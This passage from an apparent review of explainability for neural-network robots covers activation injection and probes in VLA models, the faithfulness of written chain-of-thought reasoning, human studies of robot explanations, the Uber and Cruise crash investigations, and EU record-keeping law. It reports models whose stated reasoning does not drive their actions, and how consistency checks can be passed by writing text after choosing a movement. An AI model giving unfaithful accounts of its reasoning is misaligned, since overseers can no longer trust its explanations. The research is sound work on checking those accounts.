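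"Followed" is also a loose term here. When the researchers shuffled the saved steps into a random order, π0.5 still counted as following task A in 87% of 54 rollouts. An arm can't reproduce a path from steps in the wrong order, so the measure must partly reflect a general pull in one direction. In a stricter comparison of the shapes of whole paths, 87% of 338 paths were closer to task A, but only 46% of those in long tasks were.

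SmolVLA is a small model whose movement generator alternates between drawing on the vision-language model and processing the movement plan. Grant and colleagues think this alternation is why injection affected it less. But the intervention was also weaker, because SmolVLA's code let them overwrite only one of the contributions to a layer's output rather than the complete output. This may explain the lower rate as much as the design does.

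SmolVLA did help them separate two kinds of failure. Injecting activations into the movement generator sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the vision-language model mostly made it stall. As a rule of thumb for models with separate parts, they suggest first checking the part that generates movement if a robot moves to the wrong place, and the part that picks the goal if it stalls.

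### The same test on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with a version of π0.5 that had learned seven tabletop tasks from 335 demonstrations. Without interference, the model succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. The experiment used two of the tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

When the researchers injected the stacking task while the instruction was about the toy, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 trials. When they injected the toy task while the instruction was about stacking, the arm did the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it first reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm did the wrong task in none of 49 trials. When they injected random numbers, it did so in one of 48.

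They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In 50 of 50 trials, the injected arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on nothing, or on the wrong block if one was there. After they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

This experiment doesn't show that the network repeats memorised paths without using its camera images. Once someone has overwritten the last layer of the action expert, the output depends only on the injected activations and on the random numbers from which the action expert starts. Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation that if those random numbers also match, π0.5 outputs exactly the movements it made in task A. They matched the random numbers on the real arm too, so the arm was in effect playing back a recording and went to the old position wherever the object was now.

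Without injection, the same network reached for the object in its new position, so it could adjust to a move of 10 to 15 centimetres, at least in this setting.

The real-arm results still show that the last layers of π0.5 contain a movement plan and that nothing after them checks the plan against the scene. They come from one model and one pair of tasks, so they don't show whether X-VLA or GR00T would behave the same way on hardware. In the simulations, the researchers did not match the random starting numbers, which adds an error of unknown size to the comparison between models.

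### Why the soup ended up on the floor

Tests without injection give better evidence about the soup. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues that moves the objects in familiar tasks. π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to between 8% and 38%, and OpenVLA's fell to zero, although the objects were in view and the instructions had not changed.

Their own rollouts fit this pattern. In one long task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in a neighbouring group, but succeeded from 23 of the 25 layouts next to these on one side and 20 of the 25 on the other. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded from 23 of the 25 layouts where π0.5 failed, so the task was possible from most of them. Changing the object's name in the instruction also did not significantly affect where π0.5's gripper ended up.

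So the most likely explanation is that the network relied too much on where objects were placed during training. An engineer can use this explanation without understanding the network's 3 billion weights. If it is right, moving the basket will cause failures, rewording the instruction won't fix them, and training the robot with the basket in more places should help. But it doesn't explain why the arm found a displaced toy or block in one laboratory when similar networks failed after smaller moves in a simulator.

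### Instructions the network registers but does not follow

To check whether activations contain some piece of information, researchers can use a probe, a simple formula trained to predict that information from the activations. Grant and colleagues trained probes to predict which kind of instruction a robot had received, such as a correct one, an empty one or one containing "don't". The probes were right more than 99% of the time in all five VLAs.

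The instructions often had much less influence on what the robots did.

| Model and tasks | Success with instruction | Success with no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one obvious goal | 100% | 96% |
| π0.5, one obvious goal | 91% | 32% |
| SmolVLA, one obvious goal | 89% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, several possible goals | 98% | 12% |
| π0.5, several possible goals | 93% | 6% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed an instruction when the scene made the goal obvious. SmolVLA did need one, so not all VLAs ignore language. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

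The evidence indicates that the word "don't" reached π0.5's activations but had little effect on the robot's movement. Reading activations to explain a robot can therefore mislead people. A probe could correctly detect the word, and a person would naturally conclude that the robot understood the order and disobeyed it. An explanation has to identify the information the network used, which requires changing that information and running the robot again.

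Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, and it completed the intended task in 12 of 150 trials. They then added one fixed pattern, calculated from earlier runs with the real instruction, to the activations in an early layer of the vision-language model. Successes rose to 113 of 150, compared with 139 with the real instruction. There were 6 successes with a random pattern of the same size and 2 with the pattern for a different task.

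This is stronger evidence than the injection into the last layers, because the rest of the network still had to compute the movement from the live images. It shows where π0.5 represents its goal and that the network uses this representation. On SmolVLA, however, the same kind of fixed pattern failed in all 150 trials, although a pattern that varied between word positions worked in 26 of 50. On OpenVLA-OFT, even the varying pattern succeeded in only 8 of 30 trials, barely more than the 6 successes with the filler alone.

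### A shortcut that worked on one model

Activation patching is slow because it takes a separate run of the network for each place tested. Attribution patching is a faster approximation. It measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each activation, then multiplies that sensitivity by the size of the change that patching would make. It takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching at every layer.

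Attribution patching can fail in the same way as LIME with a narrow setting. On a pale floor, a tiny change in brightness doesn't affect the delivery cart's braking score, so the method would wrongly predict that a dark mat has no effect either.

Wulff and Cangelosi tested the shortcut in October 2026 on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 steps from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways, from swapping in a synonym to deleting the instruction. They then compared the shortcut's estimates with real activation patching at selected layers. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is indistinguishable from no relationship.

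The worst errors came from direction words. When the researchers changed "left" to "right", the shortcut estimated almost no effect at several of π0.5's layers, or a slight one with the wrong sign, while real patching found a large effect. Leaving out direction words raised the correlation only to 0.097.

An engineer who had validated the shortcut on GR00T would have had good reason to trust it, but it gave nearly meaningless numbers for π0.5. The engineer could not easily have predicted this from the designs, because both models generate movements by flow matching and have a separate movement generator. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that π0.5's layers interact less linearly, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

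Their study also suggests that some robots ignore language only partly. Both models reacted strongly to direction words and to missing instructions, but much less to rephrasing or to the names of objects that weren't there. These reactions are changes in the predicted movement at single moments of a recording. The robot never acted on the changed predictions, so the changes might have made no difference to the task or might have built up over a rollout.

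### Limits of the tools or limits of the networks?

Some of these failures probably come from the tools. An SAE gives each feature a single direction in activation space, which suits something that is either present or absent. A robot also has to track quantities such as the angle of its wrist, and an angle needs two numbers because it returns to its starting point after a full turn. An SAE can only cover such a quantity with many small features, each active over part of the range.

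*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes an alternative in which one feature can span several directions. The researchers found that it represented such quantities better than SAEs did in VLAs, and they could use its features to change which object a robot went for and where it reached. They also traced one behaviour, recovering from a failed attempt, to the training data, and found that leaving out about 1.4% of that data changed the behaviour markedly. If an explanation names the demonstrations that produced a behaviour, a robot's owner could act on it without looking at any activations.

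The limits found in these experiments differ from one network to another. An SAE copy that paralyses OpenVLA leaves π0.5 unharmed, and a pattern that gives π0.5 its goal does nothing for SmolVLA. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that VLAs are impossible to explain, but the limits are still a serious practical problem. A successful check on one VLA is weak evidence that the same method will work on another, so for now an engineer who changes the robot's network has to repeat the rollouts.

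## Studies of robots that explain themselves to people

An engineer can repeat rollouts until the cause of a failure is clear, but someone who shares a kitchen with a robot needs a different kind of help. Whether an explanation meets Khan and Olds's average-person standard, from *When neuro-robots go wrong*, depends partly on the listener, so testing it requires experiments with people. An explanation may lead people to trust a robot, help them fix it or let them predict its next move, but doing one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

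### Trusting a robot and helping it

In 2019 Edmonds and colleagues taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot combined a planner, which chose steps such as pushing and twisting, with a model of the forces people's hands applied in demonstrations. The researchers showed videos of the robot to 150 people in five groups. One group saw no explanation, and the other four each saw one of the following: the planned steps, the forces, both, or a text summary. Everyone then rated their trust in the robot and tried to predict its next action from video alone.

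People who had seen both the steps and the forces did best on both measures. Those who had read the summary trusted the robot about as much as those who had seen no explanation. Showing people the parts of the system that contributed most to the robot's performance did not necessarily do the most for their trust, so a designer can't choose an explanation based only on what makes the robot work.

More trust is also not always better. If a robot drops every second glass, an explanation that makes people trust it more does harm.

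Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested whether non-experts could identify why a household robot had failed and what would fix it. The explanations that helped most described the context of the failure and what the robot had already done. For example, a person can work out that they should move a box if the robot says "I found the cup, but a box is blocking my arm", but not if it says only "I could not pick up the cup". The researchers wrote the first explanations by hand and then trained a network to produce them. The network's explanations worked as well as the handwritten ones, even in an office that was not in its training data.

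### The NICO experiments

NICO is a child-sized humanoid robot from the University of Hamburg, with a speaker and lights that form facial expressions. Kerzel, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022), in *What's on Your Mind, NICO?*, reanalysed seven earlier experiments with the robot, which had 240 participants in total. In six of the experiments, participants rated the robot.

| What NICO did | Participants | How people's ratings differed |
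|---|---|---|
| Showed emotions on its face | 20 | More human-like and lively |
| Used gestures and expressions while giving advice | 45 | More human-like and lively |
| Showed emotions during a competitive game | 22 | More lively and likeable |
| Described its actions and asked for help while learning to grasp | 24 | More human-like, lively and safe |
| Remembered people and talked to them about themselves | 27 | More likeable and safe, but less socially acceptable |
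| Gave reasons for its moves in a board game | 92 | More human-like and lively |

Most of these experiments did not test explanations of why the robot did something. Kerzel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of explaining from the effects of emotion and personal conversation after the fact. The grasping experiment at least recorded what people did. They stepped in on their own initiative to handle the robot or the object more often when NICO itself described its actions and asked for help than when an experimenter did this.

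In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues ran the board-game experiment, the only one in which NICO gave reasons for a neural network's decisions. Ninety-two participants watched online clips of two simulated NICOs playing ultimate tic-tac-toe, which 84 of them had never played. In two of the three groups, one robot gave a reason for each move, such as blocking its opponent, and the other only announced its moves. In the third group, neither robot gave reasons. Participants bet on the winner after each of three clips.

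The explaining robots did not seem more intelligent, competent or safe than the others. They received 90 of the 183 bets in their two groups, or 49%. Both robots used the same network and played equally well, so it would have been a mistake to favour the explaining one. This also meant the experiment could not show whether explanations help people recognise a better player.

The robot's reasons came from a separate program, not the network. The program applied 12 handwritten rules to the board and the chosen move to produce a plausible justification, and Kerzel and colleagues say that these explanations were not faithful. People still found the robot livelier, perhaps because it talked more, so a high rating is not evidence that an explanation is true. The participants were also not very representative of the general public, since 54 were students and 48 had a background related to computer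 science.

Kerzel and colleagues also built an explanation that does use a network's output. When NICO looks for objects on a table, its vision network gives each detection a confidence score. If two detections cover almost the same area, the robot keeps the one with the higher score. It can report, for example, that it found a lemon with a confidence of 0.77 but discarded it in favour of a peach with 0.93. This is a faithful account of how the robot chose between the two labels, and a person could respond by moving the fruit. However, it doesn't explain why the network gave the peach a higher score.

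A heat map might show which pixels mattered to a network. Weber and Wermter (2020), in *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability*, point out that a humanoid robot can't easily convey such a map through speech and gestures. So some of what researchers can correctly learn about a network is hard for the robot to communicate.

### Predicting what the robot will do

Weber and Wermter also warn that a local explanation can mislead people who use it to predict a robot's behaviour. If the delivery cart has two reasons to stop, a box and its dark mat, but announces only the box, a person who moves the box will wrongly expect the cart to drive on. This correct but incomplete explanation leaves the person worse off than no explanation would.

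Researchers can test for this by showing people new scenes and asking what the robot will do, as Edmonds and colleagues did. The scenes have to include unusual cases such as dark mats, because almost anyone can guess that a cart will brake for a box. Prediction tests would also clarify Khan and Olds's standard. Even if people feel satisfied, they have probably not grasped the basis of the robot's behaviour if they can't predict what it will do next in a slightly different corridor.

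### Robots that write before they act

A newer approach has the robot's own network write out its reasoning before it chooses a movement. Zawalski and colleagues introduced this in 2024 as embodied chain-of-thought, after the "chain of thought" that language models write before answering a question. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, describe the usual sequence. At each step, the network

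1. restates the task;
2. writes a plan;
3. names the current subtask, such as picking up a banana;
4. writes a simple movement command;
5. notes visual details, such as the objects in view;
6. outputs the movement itself.

Each part becomes input for the parts that follow, so the text can affect the movement. Zawalski and colleagues reported that this raised OpenVLA's success rate on difficult tasks by 28 percentage points without new robot data. People could also correct the reasoning. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) reported in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that rewriting it once per attempt, based on human feedback, raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

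*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that is faithful. Under its strict definition, the reasoning text is faithful only if what the robot sees affects what it does through that text alone. For example, if someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text, the car must turn right, even if the camera image favours going straight.

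Fluent text can easily fail this test, because the network usually still receives the image as input when it selects the movement. It may compute the movement directly from the image and generate a sensible reason alongside it. The text and the movement will then agree because both are based on the same scene, but the text will not have caused the car to move.

The strict definition may be too demanding for a robot. "Turn right" doesn't specify a steering angle, so the car has to get such details from the image. A car that ignored everything its text left out would also be dangerous. A more practical standard would require the text to name the main causes of the movement, and the movement to change when those causes change.

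### Changing the reasoning to see what happens

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four driving models and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning, so that sensitivity to wording would not count as sensitivity to meaning. The first three columns of figures below give the remaining effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras. The last column shows how often the path ended on the side, left or right, that the unedited text had named.

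| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with filler | Decision in text changed | Path matched stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | About 0% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA usually drove the way its text indicated, but putting meaningless filler in the text changed its path more than changing the stated decision did. The text and the path probably agree because AutoVLA produces both from the same images and driving instructions. Someone who checked only whether they agreed would have judged AutoVLA's explanations faithful.

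Alpamayo-1.5 has the opposite problem. Changing the meaning of its text affected its path more than for any other model, yet the path matched the stated side less than half the time. Part of the mismatch could come from the measure, because a car that nudges left on a road bending right may still finish to the right of where it started. But AutoVLA scored 89% on the same driving scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended a median of only one centimetre apart.

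Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. The percentages may understate the practical effect of this coupling, because they use a drastic change, blanking every camera, as the comparison. When the researchers changed the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text, the end of its path moved about 2.1 metres further than when they only paraphrased the text. That is more than the width of most cars.

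The researchers also removed objects from the camera images. The models' new reasoning never treated the missing object as still present, so the text responded to the scene, but the path did not always change to match the text. In one case, removing an object changed Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to prevent such mismatches in the Alpamayo models. Each training explanation named an explicit driving decision and only those causes that motivated it and were already observable. Good training examples were evidently not enough to make the model's own explanations match its driving.

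Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that how accurately a model answers questions about causes is almost unrelated to how accurately it drives. Across 13 models, the correlation between answer accuracy and path error was −0.1. This result compares different models, so it doesn't show whether a particular model uses its reasoning. In a more direct test, the researchers gave Alpamayo-1.5 reasons for conflicting actions, and its path did not change. However, that test used one scene, and Manalu and colleagues found an effect when they averaged over hundreds.

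Trinh and colleagues found a much stronger effect in DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm. They gave it instructions that named the wrong objects, such as "turn on the cream cheese box" instead of "turn on the stove". When they replaced the reasoning the network generated from these instructions with what it would have generated from the correct ones, its success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points, with improvement on all ten tasks. They ran 600 attempts per condition.

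Success was still 38.0 points lower than with correct instructions throughout. The wrong instructions had therefore lowered success by 85.8 points, and the correct reasoning restored a little over half of that. The researchers had expected a remaining gap of only 5 to 15 points. The wrong instructions must have kept influencing the arm without going through the reasoning, the kind of bypass that Foutter and colleagues describe.

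The arm may depend more on its reasoning than the cars do because its surroundings show less about the task. All ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the image can't show whether the arm should turn on the stove or move a bowl. On the road, the cameras and the car's recent motion often show most of what to do next. If this explanation is right, written reasoning will be most faithful when it contains information the robot can't get elsewhere.

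### Training robots to do what they write

Developers can directly train a robot's statements to match its actions. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) reports that such training raised the agreement between a robot's stated and actual gripper position from 69.8% to 91.8%. *Do What You Say* (2025) warns that without this training, a robot's movements may serve a completely different subgoal from the one in its written plan, and proposes checking the movements against the plan while the robot runs.

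Foutter and colleagues trained a separate network to check whether each part of a car's reasoning followed from the part before and whether the car's path matched the reasoning. They then rewarded a driving model for passing these checks. On German roads, 61.4% of its responses were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but its path error was about 4% larger.

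They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Another model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but then sped up, while the model trained for consistency braked. However, the model trained for consistency responded appropriately, with matching reasoning, in only 7.6% of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. These numbers are too small to show that the training helped.

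Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training also has a built-in weakness, because a network can pass every check by choosing its movement first and then writing text to match. Only interventions like those of Manalu and Trinh can rule this out.

### Explanations that come too late

LIME was too slow for Khan and Olds because it runs the network many times to explain one decision. Its standard software still does this, using 1,000 altered copies of an image. A controller that takes 50 milliseconds per image would need 50 seconds to process them one by one. Modern hardware can process many copies at once, so the wait may be much shorter, but explaining a decision this way still takes far more computing than making it.

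Written reasoning avoids those extra runs but causes its own delay, because the robot can't act until the text is finished. Duan and colleagues measured about 5 seconds per step for embodied chain-of-thought in simulation. In that time, a delivery cart with a braking distance set at 1 metre would travel 5 metres at 1 metre per second. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) lists delays of 1.3 to 9.3 seconds for driving models that reason in text. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 18 to 129 metres in that time.

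Duan and colleagues cut the delay by reusing text. On average, only 8.4% of a robot's written plan changed from one step to the next, so the network didn't have to finish a new plan before each movement. Generating the parts of the reasoning in parallel reduced the delay to about 2.2 seconds. Letting the robot move without waiting for the latest reasoning reduced it to 0.7 seconds, and on a real arm the success rate rose from 64% to 70%.

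The fastest version was generally less faithful, however. Duan and colleagues measured this by cutting the reasoning short at different points and checking how much the movement changed. If the robot moves the same way without the rest of the text, that text probably had little effect. In the fastest version, the text often describes a scene from a moment ago, so the network has more reason to rely on the current image. (This measure also has a blind spot, since a model like AutoVLA can react strongly to missing text while largely ignoring what the text means.)

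*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) treats the speed of planning and the plan's influence on movement as separate requirements, and reports problems with both in robots that plan a series of positions before moving. Writing a seven-position plan took 57 consecutive passes through the language network, and the planned position then contributed little to the movement.

A separate AI agent could watch the robot and explain its mistakes. *RoboThink* (2026) notes that such an agent can identify why a robot is failing but acts too slowly to control it. The robot's own network is fast enough but has not been trained to interpret corrections to its motion. *RoboThink* therefore trains the network to use the agent's feedback.

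People need time to read an explanation, however quickly a computer generates it. The driving models in *Devil is in Narrow Policy* write rationales of about 100 words, which take roughly 25 seconds to read at an ordinary speed.

A robot can give people more time by announcing what it is about to do. Its plan is a good thing to announce because it changes little from step to step, so a person can hear it before it goes out of date. "I'm taking this to room 12" may still be useful a minute later, while the reason for one turn of the wheels is out of date almost immediately.

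## Accident records and legal duties to explain

The best-documented failures of robots in use involve self-driving cars, which are neuro-robots in the broad sense. Accident investigators have much more time than bystanders and may spend a year studying a few seconds of driving. They have explained two of the worst failures in detail without a full account of any neural network.

### A death in Tempe

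On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the system classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

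| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
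| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time. The system didn't detect that she was crossing because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the label. It needed at least two positions to detect sideways movement, and each new label left it with one. It then relied on what objects of that kind usually do, predicting that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and unknown objects would stay still. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

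At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, and the system detected an emergency but held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause because it worried about false alarms. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, Uber's design allowed hard braking only if that would prevent the crash altogether. By then it wouldn't, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

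This record is detailed enough to calculate how other designs might have performed. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. It needed about 27 metres to stop at the system's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, so braking within that limit could no longer have prevented the collision. But if it had braked that hard from the start of the emergency, it would have hit her at a little under 30 km/h (ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force).

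Nobody needed the network's weights to find any of this or to act on it. Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can't prevent a crash. The table doesn't explain why the software classified the woman as a vehicle at one moment and as an unknown object the next. An engineer who wants to know which other pedestrians the software would mislabel has to study the part that assigns the labels.

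The NTSB's official explanation has even less to do with the network, and a perfect account of every network in the car would have contained none of it. The agency listed the probable cause as the operator looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to stop them from becoming complacent about the automation. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

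### The Cruise dragging

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over, stopped, then set off again with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024) combined the two firms' reports into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

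Cruise's robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car only until those two collided, a limit that Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) omits when it summarises Exponent's findings. On Koopman's timeline, one of the taxi's cameras captured that collision 2.9 seconds before the taxi itself hit her. About 0.9 seconds after the first collision, the software lost continuous track of her. It recognised her on and off after that, for the last time 0.3 seconds before the taxi's impact. When the taxi finally braked, it was reacting to an unidentified object on the road. If it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, it would not have touched her.

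Losing track of her also led to the dragging. The software classified the collision by where it had tracked objects just beforehand. At that moment the taxi's own body hid most of the woman from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, and the software registered a hit from the side. Its designers had programmed the taxi to pull over out of traffic in such cases, and it started to do so a twentieth of a second after stopping. A wheel was slipping against the woman's legs, which a side camera had in view the whole time, and the taxi stopped again only because the software treated the slipping as a fault in the car's movement.

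Exponent found no hardware or software failure, although an error in the taxi's map helped set it moving again. The explanation still applies beyond this accident. Cruise warned in its recall notice, published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that the same thing could happen after any collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path.

Koopman thinks the more important failure came earlier. Almost five seconds before the taxi's impact, its software had predicted paths for the woman and the other car that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility. The taxi had also sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing its own lane, because a trained network predicted, correctly, that she would be gone in time. But Koopman points out that California requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks, and we can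 judge the taxi by that rule without knowing how the network made its prediction.

Cruise's staff struggled to explain the crash that night for reasons that had little to do with AI. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, the staff first worked from a 14-second video that didn't show the dragging. Shortly after midnight they drafted a statement telling reporters that the taxi had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. A full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify anyone until 6:28. In the meantime an engineer had worked out from other data that the taxi had moved.

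By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging. Cruise decided to show the video without explaining it, and didn't mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, so that conclusion deserves some caution.

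### The cases nobody investigates

These two cases are not a fair sample of robot failures. Someone was killed or badly hurt in each, the cars had kept detailed logs, and the companies were under pressure to hand over those logs. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's fleet of 40 cars in Tempe had been in earlier crashes, and that Arizona's authorities had collected no information to monitor the safety of self-driving cars. A minor failure, such as a household robot dropping a glass, does not get a 20-month investigation. Investigators may be able to explain a much smaller share of all failures than the Tempe and San Francisco cases suggest.

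Even when a failure makes the news, people may learn what a robot did but not why. Suppose a driverless taxi enters a stretch of freeway closed for construction. It might have failed to detect the closure, detected the cones but misjudged which lanes were shut, or recognised the closure and planned a path through it anyway. Each fault needs a different repair, and investigators could use logs like those from Tempe to tell them apart.

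### Modular and end-to-end driving

Investigators could read the Uber and Cruise logs because both cars had a modular design. Separate programs detected objects, labelled them, predicted their paths and chose a movement, and each passed its result to the next. If the later programs receive information about the road only through these results, the logged steps are almost guaranteed to be faithful, since changing "bicycle" to "pedestrian" changes the planner's input. Written reasoning in a VLA is not guaranteed to be faithful, because the network can choose a movement without using it.

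An end-to-end driving system uses one network, or several joined together, trained to turn camera images into driving commands. If such a system had driven the car in Tempe, the record might have contained every image, command and activation, but no line showing the classification change from "bicycle" to "unknown object". To find out what affected the driving, investigators could have replayed the images with the bicycle removed, or patched in activations from another run. These experiments need a working copy of the network and probably a simulator, whereas anyone can read the NTSB's table. Even if a probe found the woman in the activations, that wouldn't show that the network used the information to drive, since the word "don't" was easy to find in π0.5's activations but the robot didn't act on it.

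But an end-to-end car would not have failed in quite the way Uber's did. The fault in Tempe was in the connection between two modules, where giving the woman a new label erased the car's record of her movement. Investigators can read such a connection because it carries only a few items of data about the whole street, but the rest of the system never receives whatever is left out.

Tesla makes a similar argument for end-to-end networks. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, wrote in October 2025 that the boundary between perceiving the road and planning a route is hard to define. In one of Elluswamy's examples, chickens are crossing the road, and in another, geese are standing on it. A planner that receives only the birds' positions can't tell whether to wait or drive around them. Elluswamy also rejects the idea that such a network can't be inspected, because Tesla can have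 it output a 3D map of its surroundings or a description in words. These extra outputs could have the same weakness as the Alpamayo models' written reasoning, since the car doesn't have to steer by them.

In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo described a compromise in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*. Its system is trained end to end, and the parts exchange learned numbers that no one can read directly, but they also produce structured descriptions of objects and the road layout. Waymo argues that these descriptions let it check the system's output while the car is driving, and that they help with training and large-scale simulation. After a crash, an investigator could read the descriptions but would still need to find out whether the car had acted on them or on the numbers.

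### A convention that does not seem to exist

*When neuro-robots go wrong* describes a European Union "Convention on Roboethics 2025" that would make logs like these compulsory by requiring complete traceability of all robots' actions, like an aircraft's flight recorder. No EU treaty, regulation or directive of that name appears to exist. Khan and Olds cite only a blog page dated 2010, from a site called *Enlightenment of an Anchorwoman*, which can't document a convention of 2025 and may have described an imagined future.

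Researchers have proposed a flight recorder for robots and published a draft standard for it in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), but the standard is not binding. The EU has joined a binding international treaty on AI, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*, but the treaty covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not specifically address robots.

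The nearest match is the European Parliament's 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which calls for advanced robots to have a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic behind the robot's decisions. It also states that an AI system's computations must always be reducible to a form humans can comprehend. Read literally, this is the kind of demand Rao considers impossible to meet for unrestricted AI. But the resolution only made recommendations to the European Commission, so robot makers don't have to comply with it.

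### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, does require some record-keeping. It covers machines such as factory arms and delivery carts, but generally not cars. If a machine's behaviour can evolve through learning, its maker must ensure that data on how its safety software reaches decisions can be recorded and kept for a year. Each version of the safety software must stay in a log for five years after it is uploaded. The log matters because retraining can change how a machine produces a behaviour without changing the behaviour itself.

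Only a national authority can demand these records, and only to check that the machine meets the Regulation's requirements. A modular cart could satisfy the duty by saving its labels and predicted paths. The Regulation doesn't settle whether a file of raw activations would be enough for a single large network. It does require learning machines, where relevant, to communicate to their operators in a comprehensible way what they are going to do and why. An announcement such as "I'm stopping because the floor ahead is dark" might meet that duty, even though it is far from a complete account of how the network works. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* points out that the Regulation doesn't regulate robots comprehensively, but argues that safety is a sensible place to start.

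Several provisions of the AI Act of 2024 are loosely called explainability rules. Article 50, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious, but does not require them to give reasons for a decision. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 12 requires automatic event logs, and Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under the original text, these two articles were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for safety components of products such as machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

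Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision significantly affects them and rests on a high-risk system from a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit. The organisation that made the decision must explain what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. A job applicant interviewed and rejected by a robot could invoke this right, but a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery cart probably could not, because steering a cart isn't on the list.

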